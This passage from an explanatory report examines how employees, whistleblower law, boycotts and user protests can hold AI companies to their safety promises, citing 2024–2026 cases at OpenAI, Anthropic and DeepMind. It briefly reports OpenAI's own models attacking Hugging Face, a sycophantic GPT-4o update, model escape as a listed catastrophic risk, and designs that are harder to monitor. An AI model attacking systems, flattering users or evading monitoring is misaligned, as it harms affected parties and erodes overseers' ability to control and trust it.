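The cause is still in dispute. Brockman called the matter "so much of a distraction", which is not the same as saying that his employees had persuaded or forced him. Other explanations are possible. The fund's tactics had embarrassed OpenAI, and Lehane had criticised them. OpenAI had moved away from the fund's other large backers, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, by supporting stronger state laws. The congressional elections were only about a month away, leaving less time to spend the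 money. Still, the staff's anger was presumably part of the distraction, so Brockman's explanation is compatible with Semafor's.

Even if the employees did cause the change, it was an easy one for OpenAI to make. The company lost no revenue, delayed no model and lost no advantage to a competitor when Brockman kept his own money. In the earlier test, *K* is the company's cost of doing what the staff wanted, and here it was close to zero. Staff pressure can work well on such questions and still fail when the company would have to turn down a large military contract.

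The employees may have influenced company policy too. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from legal liability. After employees expressed disappointment, it dropped that support and endorsed a much stronger bill. Lawmakers and outside critics may also have affected the decision. A safety law would restrain OpenAI more than one donor's change of mind would.

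### Scarcity, knowledge and money

Some employees are harder to replace than others. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and its managers worry about losing researchers. But KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, relayed an estimate that Google let go of 1,500 to 3,000 engineers in 2026. Former and current Google staff told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position since the Maven protest. A few hundred leading researchers may therefore have more power than thousands of other employees.

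AI may weaken even the researchers' position. Anthropic disclosed in June that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. People still choose the work and check the results, so this does not mean the company could do without 80% of its programmers. But a strike does less harm to a company as it learns to do more with fewer people. DeepMind organisers gave this as a reason to form a union now, before the company can claim that software could do their jobs.

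Employees often know much more than outsiders, but they may not know about a particular breach. OpenAI needed about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. In the April letter at Google, signatories argued that the company's own representatives would be unable to learn how the military used its models on classified systems. According to The Next Web, Liguori, who was still at DeepMind then, said managers mostly responded to such worries by encouraging staff to trust them to sign good contracts. Employees who cannot see how customers use a model have to rely on the company's promises, as outsiders do.

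The premise about money is the hardest to test, because people seldom have to choose publicly between their shares and the mission. The sums have become very large. Fortune (2026) reported that when SpaceX listed its shares in 2026, about 400 current and former employees held stakes worth more than $100 million each. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares and expects a safety delay to reduce their value by 10%. Supporting the delay would cost her $200,000 even if nobody punished her. Resigning could cost her more if some of her shares had not yet vested. Many people would still support the delay, but a petition cannot show how many if signing it puts no money at risk.

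### Pledges and the fear of acting alone

A petition tells managers what employees want. A pledge tells them what the employees themselves promise to do. Employees can make three kinds:

- **A resignation pledge** is a promise to leave if the company crosses a stated line, such as selling a model for use in fully autonomous weapons.
- **A threshold pledge** is a promise to act only if enough other people make the same promise.
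- **An equity pledge** is a promise to give away shares or the money from selling them.

All seven of Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each was worth about $3.7 billion. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted by NDTV, that employees had also pledged shares "worth billions at current prices", and the company said it would match their gifts.

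Such a pledge reduces the personal reward for breaking a safety promise. If a delay cut Anthropic's value by 10%, a founder with $3.7 billion in shares would lose $370 million on paper. If he had promised 80% of his shares to charity, only $74 million of that loss would come from money he meant to keep. But the causes he cares about would lose the other $296 million, which gives him an unselfish reason to avoid the delay. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI creates the same problem. An equity pledge also does not commit anyone to speak up, stop work or leave.

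Resignation pledges come closer to enforcing a company's promise, but they are frightening to make alone, because someone who resigns alone may lose her income and shares while the company carries on as before. Neither "We Will Not Be Divided" nor "Pacing the Frontier" included one. People who speak up may also fear dismissal. In October 2026, OpenAI was in a public dispute over its firing of safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

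A threshold pledge is meant to reduce this fear. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers is about to break a safety promise:

- 50 would stop work on the model whatever anyone else did.
- 150 would stop only if at least 200 people took part, counting themselves.
- 200 would stop only if at least 400 took part.
- 600 would keep working in any case.

Without a pledge, the first 50 employees stop work and the rest see that only 50 have stopped. Nobody joins them, although 400 people were willing to stop if they could be sure the others would too. The company can then reassign the work of those 50.

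Suppose an outside lawyer secretly collects signatures from researchers, who each promise to stop work if at least 400 people sign. The lawyer reveals the names only if that happens, so researchers can sign safely, knowing they won't end up protesting in a group of 50. If 400 sign, the company would lose 40% of its researchers at once and would find it much harder to dismiss them all.

The plan can still fail if the organisers set the threshold too high. If they had asked for 500 signatures, the lawyer would have collected 400 and revealed none, and the company would never have learned how many people objected.

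People can also break their pledges. Suppose 10% of each group of signatories backs out on the day, leaving 360 people. The 180 remaining members of the most cautious group wanted a protest of at least 400, so they go back to work. That leaves 180 people, which is too few for the 135 who wanted at least 200. They go back too, so 40 broken pledges have reduced a protest of 400 people to 45. Organisers can guard against this by waiting for more signatures than they need, or by having each signatory put money in escrow and lose it if she backs out.

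A company can encourage people to back out of a pledge by offering more pay to the researchers it needs most. It can also dispute whether the pledge's condition has been met. A pledge to stop work if Google allowed its models to be used "without appropriate human oversight" would have led to an argument over the word "appropriate" when the Pentagon contract appeared. A better pledge would name something employees can observe, such as the release of a model before an outside laboratory has finished a particular test.

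"We Will Not Be Divided" had part of what a threshold pledge needs. Its organisers checked that signatories worked at the companies and kept names secret on request, but signatories did not promise to act. The planned union ballot at DeepMind would go further in one respect, because British law would oblige the company to respect the result. A recognised union could also organise a strike. Liguori said the staff were not close to striking, but that companies whose models need constant maintenance "cannot afford strikes".

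## Resignation, gag clauses and whistleblowers

An employee who objects to her company's conduct can act alone, whereas a strike needs hundreds of people. She can resign, which deprives the company of her work. She can criticise it publicly, which gives outsiders information but may breach a contract she signed. Or she can report the problem to an official or manager listed in a whistleblower law. The law forbids the company to punish her for this, but the public may never hear of her report. The press often calls people who do any of these things whistleblowers, even though those who resign publicly may have no broken promise to report, and those who report one may want to keep their jobs.

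### What a resignation tells outsiders

A resignation is stronger evidence that someone believes her own warning if she gives up something she could have kept by staying quiet in her job. AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares that vest, which employees earn by staying for a set time. Suppose a researcher has $1 million in unvested shares. If she leaves the industry, she loses the shares and her salary. If a competitor hires her and grants her $1.5 million in its own shares, she is better off, and outsiders learn much less from her departure.

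Some well-known departures from OpenAI in 2024 are hard to interpret for this reason. Jan Leike had co-led a safety team to which OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power. He said on leaving that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), he and the co-founder John Schulman both joined Anthropic, while Sutskever founded his own company. A sincere critic who thought Anthropic was safer might well go there, but so might someone who wanted a better job.

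Giving up a lot of money to resign shows that a person believes their warning, but not that the warning is correct. Resigning also removes a critic from the company. By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a reckless release. If 15 of them resign and the company replaces them with people who would not object, only 15 researchers will object to the next reckless release.

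Employees who stay are not guaranteed influence either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish research on the risks of AGI.

### How contracts silence people who leave

Most technology companies make their staff keep trade secrets. A non-disparagement clause goes further by forbidding even criticism that reveals no secret. Companies usually put the clause in an exit agreement and offer severance pay to employees who sign.

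OpenAI instead used equity its employees had already earned. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company's paperwork let it cancel departing employees' vested equity unless they signed a release within 60 days. The release barred them from ever criticising OpenAI and from revealing that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

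Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained the provision. He may not have read every clause, but he was responsible for the terms he signed. Within days OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

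A threat to take back vested equity can keep former employees quiet even if the company never carries it out. A former employee with $2 million in vested shares would have risked losing all of them by publishing one critical essay. Before May 2024, outsiders who heard no complaints from people leaving OpenAI could easily have concluded that those people had none, because the exit agreement also kept the reason for their silence secret.

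In the summer of 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disclosed that Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said their routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had been removing them since 1 June, and that it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could say they had signed one. Neel Nanda, a former employee, answered that his agreement had very explicitly forbidden him to mention it.

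Anthropic's terms put less money at risk than OpenAI's, but they too required signers to keep the gag clause secret. By McCandlish's own account, Anthropic began removing these terms only after OpenAI's had caused a scandal.

In March 2025 Meta enforced a non-disparagement clause by persuading an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company. Meta relied on her 2017 severance agreement and called the book false and defamatory. The case showed that such a clause can restrict someone nearly eight years after she leaves, though the dispute was not about an AI safety promise.

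### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reported it the same day. The signatories asked companies to adopt four principles. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws cover illegal acts and many of the dangers of AI were not yet regulated.

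| Principle | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No agreement may forbid criticism about risks, and no company may punish critics through their vested pay | OpenAI and Anthropic dropped their standard clauses in 2024. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 added that any remaining clause must allow people to raise safety concerns |
| Staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI has a hotline and published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. California now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but not one that leads to an independent body |
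| Staff may discuss risks openly, including with the public, if they protect trade secrets | Employees of both companies do so, but OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 raised doubts about where the limits are |
| No company may retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No leading company appears to have accepted this |

The fourth principle is the most contentious. Joshua Achiam, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would let individual employees release confidential information on their own judgment, which could be dangerous. For instance, an employee trying to prove that a model could help build a weapon might reveal how. But if companies accept no version of the principle, they can ignore an internal warning and use confidentiality rules to keep it from the public.

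### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a series of posts on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

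The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Leike's resignation two years earlier reached 6 million, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on the affair.

Coxon had given up money to leave. He said he had worked at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had attacked that company just as harshly. His short stay limits what he could have seen at Anthropic. Most of the three years of research he described at the two companies was at OpenAI.

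He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a commitment, and he told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would have to do so later if it stayed under pressure to race. He objected to the race itself, and that objection would apply even if Anthropic kept every promise it had made. His resignation is good evidence that he was frightened, but it gives outsiders almost no evidence about whether Anthropic keeps its promises.

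Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That was a personal estimate, but readers who doubted a junior researcher with four months in the job could now hear the same warning from one of the company's senior scientists. paddo attributes the size of Coxon's audience to these replies.

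Anthropic officially responded by pointing to its safeguards. Amodei then told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But they disagreed about what to do, as Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei had just published an essay that favoured "pacing" and ruled out a halt to training. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a little harsh, since the essay also invited outside evaluators to check Anthropic's work, but Amodei did not give up a model or a launch in response to the warning.

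Politicians, including some who rarely spoke about AI, reacted more strongly than they did to earlier resignations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They introduced it later that month, but it has not become law.

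Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Republican leaders showed little urgency. The House had only four more working days before the November elections. Senator Ted Cruz said he was working with Senate Majority Leader John Thune on a bill about catastrophic risks, but Thune had started on that legislation well before Coxon resigned.

New York City's council moved faster, asking Coxon to testify on 5 October at a hearing with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Three of those companies agreed to come only after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). One proposal before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay after a report. This would partly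 replace the income that people risk by speaking out, but it could also tempt some to exaggerate.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, worked on safety and had often posted about it in the preceding weeks. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in OpenAI's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

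A week later they published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and each gave an account of the events:

- Korbak said he had made every effort to follow OpenAI's rules for dealing with outside investigators, which the company was still writing during the investigation.
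- Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

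OpenAI replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It also said, according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026), that it had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but it did not describe the breach. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

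The two sides contradict each other on whether the rules were clear. An independent lawyer could probably settle that by comparing dated copies of the rules with the researchers' messages. The rest of OpenAI's case is harder to judge, because the company cannot publicly describe a secret without revealing it.

Later in October, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes these details. This is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because many people who value their privacy would use the setting, as would someone leaking secrets. It may also have deleted messages that could have cleared the researchers, who say they never shared OpenAI's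 confidential information with anyone outside the company.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He said he had sent a safety document to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at the company. OpenAI said it did not fire him over the security concerns he had raised. If OpenAI then wrote a clear rule on what staff may share with outside experts, publishing it now would strengthen its case against the three in the current dispute.

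The dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to outside investigators, even if OpenAI was right. Staff who do not know what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious ones will say less. This lowers *p*, the chance in the earlier test that someone outside management notices a breach. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise of access for auditors.

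On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Casar, sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. It is unclear whether OpenAI has answered, or whether the Safety and Security Committee has looked into the dismissals.

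### What the law protects

Casar and his colleagues called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the law may not treat them that way. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who said that California protects people who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. He knew of no law that would cover disclosures to an outside safety group, and thought there probably should not be one.

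California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, has its own whistleblower rules. The table compares them with a bill in Congress and the European Union's rules.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | Workers, including contractors and former staff |
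| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's AI safety rules | Breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the EU's AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Federal authorities, Congress or a manager | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
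| Status | In force | Introduced in May 2025 but not passed | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

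The protection is fairly strong for people who qualify. A company may not use a contract to stop them from reporting. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and pass the reports to their directors at least every quarter.

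The law is much less useful when a decision is reckless but legal. Casar's letter, which cites The New York Times, gives a possible example. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If a researcher in California heard that answer and wanted to take the matter further, four things would decide whether SB 53 protected her.

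1. **Her job.** A researcher who assesses safety risks is probably covered. One who works on pretraining, as Coxon did, probably is not.

2. **The size of the danger.** She needs reasonable cause to believe that the tests create a specific danger on the scale the law requires. Before the attack, she would have known only that something might go wrong. Even the attack itself is not known to have injured anyone.

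3. **The company's own promises.** SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework promised to monitor every such test, she can report a violation without proving that a catastrophe is likely. If it promised only "appropriate" monitoring, she may have no violation to report. A company that makes vaguer promises therefore also gives its employees less protection.

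4. **The person she tells.** She can go to her manager or the attorney general. If she goes to METR or a journalist instead, SB 53 does not protect her, however serious the danger.

The same rules make a claim difficult for Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They worked on safety, so they may well have been covered employees, but the rules do not protect their contacts with outside organisations. They would have to show that OpenAI fired them partly because of protected reports to managers or officials.

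The federal bill would help the researcher more, because it covers a company's failure to respond to a serious danger even if the company has broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with support from both parties. British law, which applies to DeepMind's staff in London, already protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger.

The EU's whistleblower rules cover only breaches of law, but a reckless decision is more likely to break the law there. The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so skipping the monitoring could itself be illegal. A worker may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she has good reason to think the danger to the public is imminent. But the protection comes from member states' laws, and a researcher employed in San Francisco probably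 could not rely on it.

In California, a whistleblower's safest course is to tell a manager first and then the attorney general, and to keep a record of both reports. The attorney general may agree that the company's decision was reckless but still find no law that the company broke.

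## Users, boycotts and user communities

Users can leave an AI company for any reason, whereas an attorney general can sue it only if it may have broken a law. For users to enforce a safety promise, they must first learn that the company has broken it, care enough to act, and have another product to switch to. Their departure must also hurt the company's revenue or reputation enough for its leaders to notice.

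Chatbot users can switch services fairly easily. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School working paper based on the card payments of 174 million consumers. The paper found that people increasingly see ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini as close substitutes, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year. But only about 2.9% of American consumers paid for any major AI service in April 2026, so most people who use a chatbot have no subscription to cancel. When a free user leaves, the company saves some computing power but loses someone it might later charge or show advertisements to.

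### Lost sales and lost reputation

King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, distinguished two ways a boycott can hurt a company. "Market disruption" makes it harder for the company to earn or raise money. "Mediated disruption" damages its reputation through a third party, usually the press.

The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) describes King's study of 133 American boycotts that national newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. About 25% of them won a concession. The target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement, and by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage. The success rate for all boycotts is probably lower, since most never make the national news. Serious accusations may also cause both heavy coverage and a falling share price, so the coverage may not explain the whole fall.

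King thinks the typical boycott has little effect on sales. He said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the best predictor of success is how much media attention a boycott creates, not how many people sign a petition or stop buying.

Sales can even rise during a boycott. In 2020 many Latino leaders called for a boycott of the food company Goya after its chief executive praised Donald Trump. Trump's supporters responded by buying Goya products. Sales rose 22% over two weeks, but the increase was no longer detectable after three weeks, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023).

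The boycott of the beer brand Bud Light did much more damage. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that sales were down 28% in the three months after the brand worked with a transgender influencer. Liaukonyte, who also studied the Goya boycott, said in MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) that it had worked best on products such as beans, which shoppers could easily replace.

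The historian Rutger Bregman applied similar reasoning to ChatGPT in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, arguing that a subscriber can cancel in ten seconds and find an equally good alternative. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* expressed more doubt, because many people have built the chatbot into their work and private lives.

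### How many people quit ChatGPT

QuitGPT, the campaign Bregman was supporting, began in early 2026 after its organisers learned that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. In Psst.org's *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers demand that OpenAI's executives commit to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's super PACs, and that the company refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. The campaign grew quickly when OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon at the end of February.

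QuitGPT's totals are much larger than the number of people known to have cancelled. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) reported that on 2 March the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million people had taken action. That total included people who had shared a post as well as people who had cancelled a subscription. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reported that by June the campaign's website claimed four million, based on signatures, social media shares and app data. Even four million would be less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* put at more than 900 million in March. The organisers estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, a figure Psst.org had not verified.

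Another figure comes from Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), which reported in June that more than 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, by QuitGPT's count. The same number had already appeared in February, in Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*, when only tens of thousands had signed up to cancel. If all 700,000 had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost

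700,000 × $20 × 12 = $168 million a year

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November, so this loss would be about 0.3% of revenue. With 200,000 cancellations, the loss would be $48 million, or about 0.1%. A boycott would cost OpenAI 5% of its revenue only if more than 10 million subscribers cancelled.

Even a boycott that barely affects total revenue can change a decision if it costs the company more than the decision brings in. Anthropic's disputed Pentagon contract was worth $200 million. If OpenAI's deal were worth about the same, losses of $168 million a year would soon exceed the gain. But a first contract can lead to much larger ones, and OpenAI had good reason to doubt that everyone who pledged would cancel.

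Harm to OpenAI's reputation could cost more. If its value fell by half a percent, the average initial drop in King's study, its owners would lose about $4.3 billion on paper at the March valuation of $852 billion. QuitGPT's organisers claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but the company's shares did not trade on a stock market, so no daily price could confirm this. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX now have daily share prices, so their leaders can see sooner, and more publicly, how investors react to a scandal.

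### The surge to Claude

Users reacted strongly in the first few days, according to independent estimates from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). On Saturday 28 February, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app almost quadrupled from the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude's US downloads grew by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and on Monday they passed ChatGPT's for the first time.

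Most of ChatGPT's users stayed. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday but were only 2% below the previous week's level, so some of the drop may have been the usual weekend decline. Its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Deleting the ChatGPT app does not cancel a paid subscription.

Anthropic's refusal explains only part of Claude's gain, and not all of that gain came at ChatGPT's expense. Claude had already climbed from 124th place in Apple's US app rankings on 28 January to the twenties before the dispute peaked, and Anthropic had recently made it easier for people to import their chatbot memory from another service. A study of seven AI assistants from 2023 to 2025, summarised in *Cybersecurity Budgeting* from the University of Maryland's Smith School, found that major launches tended to enlarge the whole market, with little sign that the leading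 apps took users from one another. Some people who downloaded Claude that weekend probably kept ChatGPT as well.

It is much less clear whether the change lasted. OpenAI has not published cancellation figures. QuitGPT pointed to a fall in ChatGPT's market share from 87% to 65% over a year, but competitors released better products during that time. The Harvard data run to April and show that switching jumps when companies release major new models. More than half of each provider's subscribers leave within a year anyway, so a few hundred thousand political cancellations would be hard to pick out. A company could also win many of those people back with its next model.

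### What OpenAI changed

Altman soon said that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to announce the Pentagon deal. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, he also promised to amend the contract to say that the government would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens. This partly met one of QuitGPT's demands, but OpenAI kept the deal.

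Users may well have helped bring about the amendment, since it followed so soon after they began leaving. But OpenAI's employees were protesting at the same time. Altman had also told staff before the deal that OpenAI would keep the same limits as Anthropic, so he had reason to clarify the contract even if nobody had cancelled. QuitGPT's organisers credit both public and employee pressure, and no published evidence shows how much each contributed.

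The campaign's other demand remains unmet. Brockman dropped his second donation to Leading the Future, but he has not promised to stop giving. QuitGPT has since brought together more than 50 organisations in a campaign called *Bleeding the Future*, which asks politicians to refuse the fund's support. If enough candidates agree, the fund will have less influence, regardless of how many people subscribe to ChatGPT.

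### Why the GPT-4o protest worked

Users had won a quicker, clearer victory six months before the Pentagon deal. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many people had become attached to the older model's manner, and Altman soon announced that it would return for paying users, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026).

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) studied 61,846 posts on X with the protest's hashtag, #keep4o. People wrote about the value they had built up through long use of GPT-4o, and many doubted that the replacement was adequate. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

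The protesters had several advantages over people trying to enforce a safety promise. They noticed the change at once because it affected their own conversations. They wanted one specific thing, which OpenAI could supply without building anything new. Those who paid could also threaten to leave, which gave their complaints more weight. In the terms of the earlier test, the chance of detection was close to 100%, and OpenAI had little to lose by giving in.

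Users persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, but the company still controlled when they could use it. It began switching some users to a different model in the middle of sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model they had chosen. On 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

### Breaches that users cannot see or may enjoy

If a company promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then skips half the tests to launch a month early, its users get a better chatbot sooner. They can't tell from their conversations that tests were skipped, and most would never ask the model about such weapons.

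If the delay would have cost $200 million, a boycott would be very unlikely to deter the company. Say outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering the missing tests, and a discovery has a 50% chance of causing a boycott that costs $168 million. The expected loss is

0.10 × 0.50 × $168 million = $8.4 million

Even if the company were certain to be found out, the expected loss would be only $84 million. All the numbers except the $168 million are invented, but they illustrate why losing users is a weak penalty for a hidden breach unless it leads to something larger, such as a lawsuit.

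Users sometimes notice a safety problem. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so flattering that many people found it unusable, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Users might have liked a milder version. OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, yet many of the #keep4o protesters wanted the older model for its personality. They may have had good reasons, since being fond of a chatbot is not always harmful. But their pressure led OpenAI to restore a model that it considered more likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance.

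Anthropic's users also respond to what affects them directly. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release after which opinion turned against the company's product. One of the main complaints was a new weekly usage limit, which could cut people off in the middle of a task. A company can learn a lot from such discussions about what its customers want, but may learn very little about whether they would forgive a broken safety promise.

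### Forums, watchdogs and surveys

Organised communities can uncover things that individual users would miss, because forums let people compare experiences and combine scattered facts. For example, outsiders could not see Anthropic's contracts, but they learned of the secret non-disparagement clauses from Oliver Habryka of LessWrong and the public replies to him.

Watchdog groups also record what companies promise and compare it with what they do. The Midas Project does this for AI companies, and Not For Private Gain did it for OpenAI's restructuring. Their work raises the chance that someone notices a breach, but they need users, journalists or officials to impose a penalty. They can examine only what is public, so a company that publishes detailed promises gives them more to criticise than one that promises nothing.

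King's research suggests that permanent organisations also help boycotts attract press coverage. Boycotts run by formal organisations received more coverage, as did those with public demonstrations or celebrity support. None of these features affected the target's share price at first, but continuing coverage later pushed it down. A watchdog that journalists already know may therefore achieve more with one well-documented breach than thousands of users who complain separately.

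Watchdogs can be partisan too. QuitGPT alleges that Leading the Future secretly ran an account posing as a violent activist, citing a Midas Project post. The charge is serious, but it comes from the fund's opponents, and a user deciding whether to boycott OpenAI would need to see the evidence linking the account to the fund.

Opinion surveys include people who never join a forum or sign a petition, but a chief executive can learn little from general trust in "AI companies" about the consequences of breaking one particular promise. People also interpret the results differently. Brockman defended his donations by citing Pew Research Center surveys that showed public concern about AI. He argued that this concern made it important to support politicians who recognise how much the technology matters, whereas QuitGPT's organisers see it as a reason to restrain the industry. Respondents give nothing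 up by answering a survey, and someone who distrusts a company may go on paying for its chatbot because it is useful.

### Rewarding publicity instead of conduct

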